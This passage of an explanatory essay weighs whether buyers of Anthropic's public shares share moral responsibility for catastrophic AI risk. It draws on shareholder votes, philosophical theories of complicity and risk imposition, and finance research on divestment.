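#### A pension saver who never knew

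A retired teacher whose pension fund bought shares in Anthropic without telling her has expressed no view about the company. She may not have chosen the pension scheme, since many employers enrol their staff automatically. Her trustees were making a decision about her retirement income. Even if she had objected, they might have had to buy the shares if they thought it was in her financial interest.

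Pension funds can also use their shares to object. In 2026 the United Church of Canada's pension plan had a proposal put to Shopify's shareholders asking the company, which makes software for online shops, to adopt an AI policy. The plan was concerned about human rights, misinformation and errors by AI agents. Through the plan, a retired minister could be a part-owner of Shopify and a critic of its approach to AI without knowing about the proposal.

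#### Someone who buys because she fears AI

Imagine a translator who thinks AI will destroy her profession within five years. She puts $5,000 into Anthropic's shares so that if it does, she will get at least a small part of the money that used to go to people like her. Like a farmer who bets on a drought, she is insuring herself against something she doesn't want. She doesn't approve of what Anthropic is doing, and might vote for any politician who promised to stop it.

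The purchase does give her a financial interest in the outcome she fears. If a law to restrict AI companies were announced, her shares would fall in value, and she might object to AI a little less than before.

This kind of *hedge*, an investment meant to offset a loss elsewhere, works only against futures in which the company does well and other people do badly. It protects well against losing a job to Claude but probably poorly against an engineered epidemic, since Anthropic's shares would likely collapse if its models had helped cause one. It gives no protection against extinction. So a person who mainly fears a catastrophe has little reason to buy the shares as a hedge. People with the translator's fears have a better reason, though their investment looks the same as an enthusiast's.

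Someone might also buy a single share in order to complain at the annual meeting. It would be strange to count this attempt to stop the company as agreement to what it does.

### Votes on AI

A shareholder's vote is better evidence of what they want than their decision to buy shares, because the question is written on the ballot. In the United States, shareholders who meet certain conditions can put proposals to a company's annual meeting, usually asking the board for a report or a new policy. Most of these proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass.

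Shareholders have voted on AI several times, though on narrower subjects than catastrophe. In December 2023, a proposal that Microsoft report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI failed with about 21% of the votes. In February 2024, a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines failed with 37.5%.

The Shopify proposal also failed, at a meeting in June 2026. *Shopify shareholders shoot down proposal to create AI policy* (Deschamps, 2026) reports that the board had argued the company's contracts and terms of service already contained clear guardrails, and that the company didn't publish the vote counts that day.

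*World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in the same month investors managing $1.15 trillion, with the support of the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Page and Brin can together defeat any such request. If they have 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal that gets 20%, about 41% of the other votes supported it.

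Exame's *Acionistas cobram explicações de gigantes de tecnologia sobre IA e clima* (2026) covered shareholder proposals asking Amazon, Meta and Alphabet how they would keep their climate promises while building data centres for AI. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, the non-profit that led the campaign, said the aim was less to win a particular percentage of the vote than to let investors signal their concern.

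Amazon's shareholders have a more realistic chance of passing a proposal, and one does mention AI labs. In December 2026 SOC Investment Group (2026) asked Amazon to report the return on its investment in data centres, its own AI models and AI labs. The group wanted to know whether the money was "paying off". It pointed out that Amazon's capital spending would reach about $220 billion in 2026, and that its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42 billion. The question is sensible, but it doesn't address whether the labs are endangering anyone. A shareholder who voted for the report would be trying to protect her savings, and voting against it would not mean agreeing to a catastrophe.

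#### Whether voting against a safety report is authorisation

Suppose a shareholder proposal asks Amazon to publish an independent assessment of whether Anthropic's next model could cause mass deaths, and to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power until the assessment is finished. The proposal explains the danger in two paragraphs, and a fund manager with 1% of the shares votes against it.

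An Amazon shareholder who votes against a proposal about this danger comes closer to authorising it than someone who only buys shares. The vote is about the danger in particular, whereas a buyer decides only how many shares to buy and at what price. He can vote the other way and keep his investment, and he is telling the company, as an owner, what it should do. If the proposal narrowly fails and the model then kills people, he can hardly say that Amazon's support for Anthropic had nothing to do with him.

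A shareholder can vote against a report without accepting the danger. He may think that the assessment would be useless, that regulators would do it better, or that Anthropic's own tests are enough. Shopify's board gave shareholders a reason of this sort, and some of them presumably believed it. A vote against the pause is harder to explain in these ways, because it lets the dangerous activity continue before anyone outside the company has checked it. Voting to build a model that the ballot described as having a 10% chance of killing everyone would come very close to authorising the risk, but no company is likely to put that on a ballot.

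Most shareholders in the funds he manages didn't take part in his decision. As a group, individuals who own shares directly typically cast votes for less than a third of them. An unreturned ballot is weak evidence of agreement, since many people throw theirs away unread.

The fund manager's vote matters because he had a small amount of power to prevent something and used that power to let it go ahead. But his vote did not give Amazon permission to endanger the public.

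Anthropic's public shareholders can't pass a proposal that the founders oppose. If one of them proposed a safety assessment at the company's first annual meeting, and every holder of a Class A share supported it, the founders, who would also be the people asked for the assessment, could still defeat it with their one Class F share.

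## Whether investors share responsibility for the risk they fund

Buying shares in a company does not give it permission to endanger the public, and most buyers neither authorise nor approve of the danger. But some buyers do give the company money, and a person can share the blame for something she had no power to permit, as when a man lends a burglar his van. Philosophers call this *complicity*, meaning responsibility for a wrong that others commit, through knowingly taking part in it or contributing to it.

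Shareholders can be complicit only if the company they fund does something wrong. If frontier AI companies may expose the public to catastrophic risk, their shareholders do nothing wrong by helping them. If the companies may not, then imposing the risk is itself wrong, and the shareholders' responsibility doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe happens.

### Profiting and enabling

The philosopher William Irvine, in *The Ethics of Investing* (1987), rejects the common view that owning shares in a bad company is wrong because the owner profits. One reason to agree with him is that people often profit from wrongs without doing anything wrong. Sandbu's *Stakeholder Duties* (2012) compares investing in a burglar with investing in a burglar alarm company, since the returns on both may rise with the number of burglaries. Similarly, shareholders in a cybersecurity firm may get richer if AI models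 make hacking easier, but hardly anyone would say that they had endangered anyone.

Irvine thought an investment is bad if it enables others to do wrong. He proposed that investors ask whether an investment of the same sort, "if made by many people", would have that effect. The condition about many people deals with the excuse that one person's $830 makes no difference to a company raising tens of billions. Larmer (1997), in *The Ethics of Investing*, replied that Irvine's test assumes a principle Irvine had rejected, that it is wrong to invest in evil companies. He may have a point, since an investor can't tell whether her money enables wrongdoing until she has decided whether the company does wrong.

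Sandbu objects that no single investor enables a large company to do anything, and that considering many investors together leads to odd results. Most shareholders bought their shares from other investors, so the company got none of their money. If enabling were what mattered, people who had bought new shares from BP decades earlier would bear more responsibility for its 2010 oil spill than those who owned the company at the time, which Sandbu finds hard to believe.

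His objection is weaker against buyers in Anthropic's offering. The company is spending their money on models it is building now, so it isn't odd to think they bear more responsibility for those models than people who bought the shares second-hand a month later.

### Whether a company acts on its shareholders' behalf

Langtry (2002) argues in *The Ethics of Shareholding* that a person can do wrong by buying shares even if the purchase changes nothing.

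1. It is generally wrong to let other people commit a series of wrongs on your behalf when you can prevent that without violating anyone's rights.
2. A company's board directs its broad activities on behalf of each shareholder.
3. A small investor can't stop the company's wrongs, but she can make sure that nobody commits them on her behalf, and the only way to do that is not to buy the shares.
4. So she may buy shares in a company that is set on wrongdoing only if she is able and willing to stop it.

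Langtry doubts that an investor could avoid the conclusion by writing to the board to say that it has no authority from her to do anything wrong, because agents can do things on a person's behalf that she never authorised. If a woman tells her agent to buy her a luxury car and he chooses a Jaguar, he buys it on her behalf even though she didn't authorise the purchase of a Jaguar. To avoid the conclusion, the investor would have to withdraw the board's authority altogether, and Langtry thinks that an investor can't do that while owning the shares.

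The second premise is the hardest to apply to Anthropic. Langtry defends it because shareholders elect directors and can remove them, but at Anthropic the founders and a trust choose the board. He partly answers this by noting that a university council's decisions carry the authority of the whole council, including members who voted against them. By the same reasoning, public shareholders might lend their authority to the three directors they vote on, even if the founders always outvote them. But they have no vote on the four directors whom the trust elects. The argument applies more easily to Amazon and Microsoft, where ordinary shareholders elect the whole board.

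Langtry extends the argument to funds. He argues that people should not invest in a fund if its policy will predictably lead it to buy shares in companies that do wrong, even if its managers don't seek out such companies. He makes an exception for people whose jobs require them to join a particular pension scheme, because avoiding it would be too great a burden. Even they may have a duty to press the scheme to screen its investments. On this view, a teacher whose pension fund bought Anthropic shares without telling her might have a duty to write to its trustees to ask for this.

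Sandbu reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines a burglar who raises money for lock picks by selling thousands of certificates, each paying a share of the loot. You buy one for a cent from an earlier investor, hoping to resell it at a profit. Your purchase doesn't enable the burglaries, and you may never receive any of the loot, but Sandbu suspects you are still "in on the act" because the burglar is acting partly for you.

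Sandbu thinks something like this happens whenever people form a company. The founders agree on a procedure for making decisions on their behalf, usually a board that appoints managers, and people who later buy shares take the founders' place in that agreement. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. If Peter and Rita agree that she will choose their holiday, Peter is committed to going wherever she decides, even if he doesn't know where that is. People who lend to the company never join the agreement, so Sandbu thinks they normally bear less responsibility than shareholders do.

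Sandbu's account fits Anthropic better than Langtry's does, because people can join an arrangement in which someone else makes all the decisions. But Peter had a say in the holiday before he left it to Rita, whereas Anthropic's public shareholders never had a say in what the company builds. Sandbu also allows that ignorance and powerlessness can excuse a shareholder. Someone who bought ten shares in the offering could claim powerlessness, but 93 pages of risk factors would make it harder to claim ignorance.

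### Taking part in harm that would happen anyway

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden. So many aircraft took part that no crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, no crew member was responsible for the destruction. Kutz thinks each crew member was accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally took part.

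This would remove the investor's excuse that Anthropic would have sold her shares to somebody else. But Kutz requires an intention to take part in a collective act, and he doesn't think ordinary polluters have that intention. Shareholders who want Anthropic to make money and cure diseases seem more like polluters than bomber crews, because they aren't aiming at mass death. However, they do share the goal of building more powerful AI, which creates the risk.

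Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, thinks Kutz excuses too many people. He would replace Kutz's requirement that a person intend to take part with a requirement that they knowingly contribute to a harmful outcome, so motorists who know about climate change share responsibility for it. By this standard, an investor who understood the danger and bought new shares would also be responsible, but one who honestly thought the warnings were exaggerated might not be. Lawson sees merit in blaming people for what they ought to have known, but leaves that question open.

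Critics of Kutz complain that his principle would make a single airman responsible for the whole bombing of Dresden. Lawson's version faces the same complaint, and he answers that people can share responsibility for an outcome to different degrees. He uses Kutz's example of a company that sells land mines. The vice-president for sales has to promote the mines, the engineer has to make sure they work, and the shipping clerk only has to get packages to the right place. Lawson thinks their responsibility decreases in that order, because their jobs have less and less to do with the harmful goal. An investor with ten shares in the company would presumably come below the clerk, since she doesn't have to do anything.

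### Degrees of contribution

Unlike Kutz, Chiara Lepora, a doctor at Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin think a contribution must be capable of making a difference to count as complicity. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their 2013 book, they write that "causally inert" involvement falls short of complicity. On their account, a backup assassin who never fires is complicit because he might have been needed, but someone who merely approves of the killing is not.

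They judge how blameworthy an accomplice is by four factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a short guide to the book, combines into a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much the person contributed to it, and *S* is how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. *R* is her responsibility for contributing, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing to a wrong. If *R* is zero, she bears no blame, which would clear the teacher whose pension fund told her nothing.

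Someone who buys a few new shares after reading the warnings has a high *R*, an *S* of about zero if she would hate a catastrophe, and a tiny *C*. She could still bear considerable blame, because *B* is enormous if the wrong is exposing billions of people to a serious chance of death. The formula can't be used to calculate how much, since nobody has units for any of these factors.

An early investor who put in billions and negotiated terms contributed far more than she did, as did a company that supplies the chips. On this account, whether shares are new or second-hand matters a great deal because it largely determines *C*.

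### New shares and second-hand shares

Buyers in Anthropic's offering paid $81.3 billion for 980 million shares. About 956 million of these were new, and existing shareholders sold the rest. The company expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 98% of what buyers paid, apparently before bankers' fees. The company also reportedly received $26 billion from a *private placement*, a sale of shares directly to chosen investors.

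Someone who bought ten shares at the offer price therefore gave Anthropic about $810 of her $830. Someone who bought ten when trading opened the next day paid $1,115, all of which went to the sellers rather than to Anthropic.

Buying shares second-hand can still help a company indirectly. People are more willing to buy new shares if they know they can sell them later. A higher share price also lets a company raise more money from each new share it issues, and makes shares worth more as pay for its staff. The question is how much one purchase, or one refusal to purchase, changes the price.

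### What finance research finds about buying and selling

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, examine what happens when investors sell shares in companies they disapprove of. The price has to fall until other people are willing to buy. A lower price raises the company's *cost of capital*, the return investors require to fund it, so some projects are no longer worth doing.

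The effect depends on how much money the disapproving investors control, how many companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. In the United States, socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The avoided shares move much like the others, so other investors will hold them for only a slightly higher expected return. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that the avoided companies' cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company raising $10 billion would have to offer investors about $440,000 more a year.

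They estimate that socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices barely changed when companies joined or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the largest social index fund follows. *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview about the research, puts the effect higher, at 8 basis points, using a generous estimate of the money involved. That is $8 million a year on the same $10 billion.

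Other studies have found bigger differences between companies. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies with worse environmental, social and governance scores had higher expected returns. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with an extra 13 basis points a month, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. But badly run or polluting companies might have to offer higher returns because investors expect lawsuits or new laws, so this doesn't show that boycotts raise their costs.

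None of these figures is about AI companies. A boycott of a few AI developers should have a smaller effect than a boycott of a quarter of the market, because other investors would have fewer shares to absorb. The effect would be larger if AI shares moved very differently from the rest of the market. Either way, one person who buys or sells Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq probably has almost no effect on what the company can build.

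Buying new shares should matter more than buying existing ones, though Berk and van Binsbergen expect it to matter mainly when a project would not otherwise get funded. If one investor turns down a profitable project, another will usually fund it. Anthropic's offering was heavily oversubscribed, so most individuals who stayed away would have left more shares for other buyers.

The orders did matter collectively. The company raised about $20 billion more for itself than it had planned on 10 November, presumably because demand was so strong. Even a small order can contribute to such an increase. If, hypothetically, the banks running the sale raised the price by $1 for every extra $10 billion of orders, only one in ten million $1,000 orders would raise the price, but that rise would bring the company $956 million. On average, each $1,000 order would therefore add about $96 to what the company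 raises.

#### Voting instead of selling

Shareholders can also try to change a company by voting. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with selling or boycotting, using a model in which companies harm outsiders and some investors care about that harm. In the model, voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly, while selling does so only if everyone cares a lot. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, but neither generally gives the best result.

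Voting can prevent harm even when shareholders care very little about strangers, because voting against a harmful plan costs each of them little. Suppose a shareholder owns a millionth of a company with a plan that would earn it $1 billion and do $5 billion of harm to strangers. If her vote decides the matter, stopping the plan costs her $1,000. If she cares about a stranger's dollar only a thousandth as much as her own, preventing the harm is worth $5 million to her, so she votes against the plan. If she sells her shares instead, someone else owns them and the plan goes ahead.

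Under this model, a worried investor might do more good by holding Amazon shares and voting than by selling them. Voting doesn't help much at Anthropic, where the founders can defeat any proposal they dislike.

In 1987 the philosopher Steven Cahn proposed a puzzle that makes selling look even worse. If owning certain shares is immoral, and entangling someone else in immorality is also immoral, then selling those shares must be immoral, because somebody has to buy them. Gordon and Sadowsky, in *Morally Principled Divestiture?*, think that two early attempts to solve the puzzle failed. The puzzle is less troubling on Lepora and Goodin's account, because if a second-hand buyer contributes almost nothing, the seller is not entangling him in much.

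### How much harm a purchase might do

A rough calculation shows why some people think even a small purchase of new shares is serious. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's $79.4 billion raised the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would cause 8 million deaths on average (0.1% of 8 billion). If each dollar contributed equally, $1,000 would account for 0.1 *expected deaths*, the same average harm as a 10% chance of killing one person.

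At the regulators' figure of $13 million per death prevented, the $1,000 purchase would do about $1.3 million in harm, while the buyer might hope to make a few hundred dollars.

The result depends heavily on the risk.

| Extra chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths per $1,000 | Value at $13 million a death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.1 | $1.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | $1,300 |
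| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001 | $1.30 |

Nobody has measured how the money affects the risk, so a person could reasonably choose any of these rows. The assumption of proportional effects is also doubtful. If an order of $1,000 adds only $96 to what the company raises, the figures fall by about nine-tenths. Counting the private placement's $26 billion as part of the same risk would lower the first row from 0.1 to about 0.08. But in that row, the harm would far exceed the buyer's profit even if her money had only a hundredth of its proportional effect.

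The example also assumes that the money makes the world more dangerous. If Anthropic's presence lowers the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, the same $1,000 prevents 0.1 expected deaths, and the buyer may also make a profit. Two people could agree on everything except the odds and reach opposite conclusions. One thinks there is a 60% chance that the money lowers the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, and so expects $1,000 to prevent 0.02 deaths on average. The other reverses the odds and expects it to cause 0.02 deaths.

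### The safer-developer argument

Anthropic's founders justify selling shares by arguing that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer. This argument is strongest if other companies will build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, because its withdrawal would then remove one of the more cautious developers. By staying, Anthropic can also show that careful testing is compatible with commercial success, which a small charity that had never built a frontier model could not do.

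Money might also let a company be more careful, because a company with tens of billions in the bank can delay a model that one running out of cash would have to release on time. The founders' control protects the decision to delay from impatient shareholders. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and that the money strengthened its resolve.

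He explained the idea to CNBC that day with a comparison quoted in Huamani (2026), *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. AI that helps build its successors is like a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can suddenly go 200. Anthropic could drive at 90 and spend the rest of its new capacity on building the model the right way. If the company does that while its competitors drive at 200, every extra dollar it has might make the world a little safer.

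Lepora and Goodin would disagree with someone who took this argument to show that investors have no wrong to be complicit in. Their book grew partly out of the dilemmas of aid agencies that supply a warlord in order to reach starving people. They think such an agency may be choosing the lesser evil, and may be right to, but should admit that it is still contributing to an evil. An investor could likewise think that Anthropic makes the race less dangerous and that it also exposes people to a risk they never accepted.

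#### Racing

The main objection is that a well-funded competitor makes everyone else hurry. Suppose Anthropic's safety work lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, but its rivals respond to its $79.4 billion in funding by cutting corners, which raises the risk by 0.4 points. An investor who considered only Anthropic's own conduct would think she had helped, even though the total risk rose by 0.1 points.

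Amodei's comparison also leaves room for doubt, since 90 miles an hour is 50% faster than the old speed. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported shortly before the offering that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This suggests that Anthropic had not slowed down so far, but it doesn't show that the company is breaking its promise, which is about confidence in safety rather than speed.

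Anthropic's defenders can reply that the race was under way before the company had much money, and that rivals with Google's or Meta's resources don't need pressure from Anthropic to move quickly. Nobody knows how fast those rivals would have moved without Anthropic, so neither side can prove its case.

#### Promises the company could take back

Amodei's pledge contains no speed limit, date or test that an outsider could apply. Anthropic decides for itself when it has enough confidence. If Amodei changed his mind or left, buyers who had relied on his words could do little about it, since the company would already have their money.

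He also has a lot to lose by waiting. His net worth rose from just over $14 billion before the offering to $22.7 billion on the first afternoon, Huamani reports. He and the other founders have said they will give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, but this is voluntary, and the remaining fifth would still be worth billions. The company has also promised to buy far more computing power than the offering could pay for, so it needs to keep selling its models. All this gives Anthropic's leaders strong incentives to conclude that a model is safe enough, though it doesn't show that the pledge was insincere.

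The founders could make the pledge harder to take back, for example by writing conditions into the company's charter or giving an outside body the power to stop a training run. Amodei has supported putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, which would at least let someone else see whether Anthropic was keeping its word. Investors would have more reason to rely on the safer-developer argument if those evaluators could also stop a training run.

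### Safety-minded people who hold AI shares

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned on 8 September, rejected the argument that a careful person should stay inside the company. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he doesn't seem to have thought the difference between them justified working for either. He also warned that some people developing AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

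His resignation seems to have had more effect than selling shares could. Huamani writes that his message started conversations across the industry, and that Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei may have been planning to write it anyway. But a skilled researcher is harder to replace than a shareholder, and people wanted to know why this one had left, which they would not have asked about an investor who quietly sold 100 shares.

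Employees who stayed are not necessarily more complicit than investors who bought shares. A safety researcher at Anthropic contributes more to the company than an investor with ten shares, but much of her work may make the models less dangerous. The investor can't choose which work their money pays for.

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to own AI shares. Some think that one person's holdings are too small to matter and that refusing to buy is an empty gesture. Others answer that an industry becomes harder to regulate as it grows more profitable and popular, so every purchase makes regulation slightly harder. They argue that even a tiny effect is worth avoiding if the danger is that everyone dies. Finance research supports the first group on second-hand shares, at least on the question of price effects.

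A well-known campaigner is in a different position, because her influence on other people could matter far more than her money. If she bought Anthropic shares, they might take the purchase as evidence that the danger was exaggerated or that the company deserved their trust.

Owning the shares may also make a person less willing to support restrictions on AI, a worry that arose with the translator's hedge. An investor could reduce the temptation by keeping the holding small. Buying $1,000 of second-hand shares would have little effect on Anthropic or her judgement, but she would also have to check her pension, since an ordinary index fund may hold much more of the same companies.

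## Whether the public's consent is needed

Investors can share in a wrong only if the companies they fund are committing one. Whether frontier AI companies wrong the public depends on the third premise of the argument from consent, that people have claims against exposure to a serious chance of death, and the fourth, that the public have not given up those claims.

### The problem of paralysis

Almost everything people do puts strangers at some risk without their consent. A driver could kill a pedestrian, an airliner could fall on a house, and smoke from a power station shortens some of the lives downwind. If everyone put at risk had a veto, traffic, air travel and most industry would stop. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes the result as "a society of stalemates", in which one man can forbid his neighbour to drive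 through town and the neighbour can forbid him to heat his house with coal.

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of killing someone violates that person's rights. He thought people have strong rights that others may not violate even for a greater total good. If any chance of killing someone violates those rights, ordinary activities such as leaving the house are forbidden to almost everyone. Permitting risks below some limit, such as one in a million, would avoid this, but Nozick pointed out that the tradition he was defending has no such limit for harms. Stealing a penny from someone violates his rights even though a penny is worth almost nothing, so it is hard to see why a small risk should be different.

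Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the question in her 1985 essay "Imposing Risks". Two cases show why it is difficult. A man who lights his gas stove to make coffee exposes the family next door to a tiny chance of an explosion, and he does nothing wrong. A man who points a revolver loaded with one bullet at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger wrongs her even if the gun doesn't fire. The size of the risk doesn't fully explain the difference, because most people would still object if the revolver had a million chambers and was no more dangerous than the stove. Nozick suggested that Russian roulette is different because it produces nothing of value and is not an ordinary, important part of people's lives. Building frontier AI is a mixed case because it is productive work that could help many people, but only a handful of companies do it.

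Nozick also considered letting people impose risks as long as they compensated anyone they hurt. He thought this would not work for acts like assault, because people would live in fear of them, and those who were never attacked would not be compensated for their fear.

Hansson's solution is to treat the right not to be exposed to risk as real but possible to override. He asks when it can be overridden, and adds that an overridden right need not disappear. For example, a firefighter may break down a stranger's door to reach a fire, but the stranger still has a claim to a new door.

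The objection defeats a claim against every risk, however small. It is weaker against the third premise, which is about serious risks, but it shows that defenders of the premise need some way to tell which risks are serious. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that it is hard to find any above 1 in 10,000. He stresses that people's acceptance of these levels doesn't prove that they are acceptable. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction this century, 0.38%, is 38 times the 1-in-10,000 level. A 10% chance is clearly serious, even if the exact threshold is uncertain.

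Philosophers have given three main answers to the question of what could override the claim, and consent plays a role in only some of them.

### A fair system of risks

Hansson arrives at his answer by trying out rules and discarding those that fail.

He starts with the rule that the total benefit must outweigh the risk. This allows a factory to poison its neighbours if the rest of the country gains enough. So he tries requiring that the benefit to each person exposed outweigh that person's risk. That would stop all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive to the shops. The rule therefore needs to cover whole practices, such as driving. If everybody may drive, each person runs a risk from the others and gets the use of a car in return.

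Even this is too narrow, because people also trade different risks. One family may live near a factory that makes a product they never use, while the people who use it live near a factory that makes something the family needs. Hansson therefore allows any exposure that belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He then adds that the system must be fair, to rule out a society in which one class does all the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. In his final version, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves her better off.

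Under the rule, a company must show why it is acceptable for Ms Smith, Hansson's example of an exposed person, to bear the risk, even if the risk is worth taking overall. But the company does not have to ask her, and the rule doesn't determine who decides whether the system is fair. Hansson calls the proposal preliminary.

### Gambles each person could accept

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) starts from contractualism, a theory developed by T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists disagree about how to apply the theory to risk. If they consider how things turn out for each person, the eventual victim always has a powerful objection. Frick instead considers each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, an approach called *ex ante* contractualism.

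Frick considers cases like this one. A virus is about to kill a million children, and a government can order only one of two vaccines. One will certainly save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Around 1,000 children will die if the government chooses the second vaccine, but each parent, thinking only of their own child, might well prefer it. Frick concludes that the government can justify the second vaccine to each child.

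This seems to allow too much. A lottery that picks a few people for lethal medical experiments might be in everyone's interest beforehand, since each person is much more likely to need the resulting cures than to be picked. Frick replies that every stage of a risky process must be justifiable to each person at the time it happens. Once the lottery has picked someone, nobody can justify the experiment to that person. The vaccine has no such stage, because nobody ever knows which child it will fail.

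*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another problem for the ex ante version. Most people think that society owes something to the victims of useful but risky practices, and the paper argues that the ex ante version cannot explain why. If the gamble was fair to the victim beforehand, it is unclear what complaint she has afterward.

The answer to Frick's question depends on whether a person would have good grounds to refuse. The question resembles a request for consent, but nobody actually asks the children or their parents.

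### Adding up the gains and losses

The simplest answer is to multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability, add up the results for everyone, and permit the risk if the total is positive. Economists and engineers often work this way. On this view nobody has a separate right to refuse, and consent matters only for its effects, such as the anger or fear people feel when they are ignored.

Hansson gives an example that makes the view look harsh. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. Or she can release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Releasing it would kill 10 people on average and sending him in would kill 0.9, so she should send him in if she goes by expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational manager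 could refuse to send him in, because doing so would be unfair to him.

He also disputes the usual defence of the method, that it works out best in the long run. If a seat-belt law cuts expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will live each year, because thousands of separate accidents average out. A nuclear war does not average out in this way, and neither does extinction, since humanity could not make up for it with better results later.

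### Driving and frontier AI

The comparison with driving is useful because it shows which features make an ordinary risk acceptable.

| | Driving | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk mutual? | Mostly. Drivers endanger one another | Everyone is in danger, but a few companies create it |
| Can people avoid it? | Partly, by keeping off busy roads | Not if it threatens everyone |
| Can anyone compensate for it? | Often, through insurance, though not for death | Not for the largest harms |
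| Is it limited in size? | Yes. A crash kills a few people | No |
| Do those exposed benefit? | Yes, including those who don't drive | Perhaps greatly, but unequally |

Anthropic's engineers would also die in an extinction caused by frontier AI, so they aren't saving themselves at other people's expense. But a farmer in Kenya doesn't put them in comparable danger, so the risk isn't mutual in the way it is among drivers, who endanger each other.

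Under Hansson's rule, this is a serious but not necessarily fatal defect. The farmer might still gain from AI, through better medicine or cheaper advice about his crops. Hansson would then ask whether the farmer gets a fair share of the advantages. At present the companies' owners stand to become enormously rich while he gets, at best, a useful service. A company could improve its case by sharing the gains more widely, but it couldn't rely on a promise to share them after the dangerous work was finished, because if the work went wrong, the people it had promised to share with might not survive.

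Frick's approach gives different answers for different people. Suppose a ten-year-old girl can expect to live another 70 years, and building superintelligence soon has a 10% chance of killing everyone almost at once. If she survives, she must gain nearly eight extra years of life, or something worth as much, to break even (90% of 78 years is about 70). If the risk is 1%, she needs less than nine months. A woman of 70 who expects another 15 years needs about 20 months to make up for the 10% risk. These calculations leave out how much each of them cares about other people dying.

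They also compare building the system now with never building it, when the more realistic alternative may be to wait. Suppose a five-year delay would reduce the risk from 10% to 1%. The girl would lose about six years of life on average if the company did not wait. But a man who will die of his illness within two years may want the company to hurry. If AI built now has a 10% chance of curing him in time and giving him another 20 years, he loses less than two years on average by waiting, so her complaint is stronger. If the chance of a cure is 50%, he loses nearly nine years and his complaint is stronger. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time would have to side with him, no matter how many children were in the girl's position. Some people will see that as a reason to distrust the method.

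Someone who adds up everyone's gains and losses would count the children. About 60 million people die each year. If AI halved that number, it would save 30 million lives a year. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million deaths on average, so the lives saved would offset the risk in less than three years. At a 10% chance, it would take nearly 27 years. The answer changes again if the calculation includes people who would never be born because of extinction, since they could vastly outnumber the people alive now.

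The views therefore differ on who may object. Someone who adds up total gains and losses could approve the gamble even if it was bad for most people now alive, as long as the winners gained enough. Frick would object if the gamble made one person's prospects much worse and nobody had an equally strong complaint against forgoing it. Hansson could object even if everyone's prospects improved, if a few people took most of the gains.

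The two views also differ on compensation. Hansson's idea that an overridden right survives would support paying the victims, while the ex ante contractualist may have trouble explaining the payment. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* goes further than either, proposing that imposing a risk of harm is wrong if the harm would exceed what anyone could realistically repair. This would rule out risking an engineered epidemic that kills a million people, even if its exact probability is unsettled, but not risking a car crash that destroys a garden wall.

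A company's defender can fairly reply that banning every irreparable risk would bring back paralysis, since drivers also kill people and nobody can repair that. But frontier AI still compares badly with driving on most rows of the table, and does best on the last. Under each of the three views, a company would get some credit for benefits to the people it endangers, but none for its investors' willingness to lose money.

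### The taxi and the bridge

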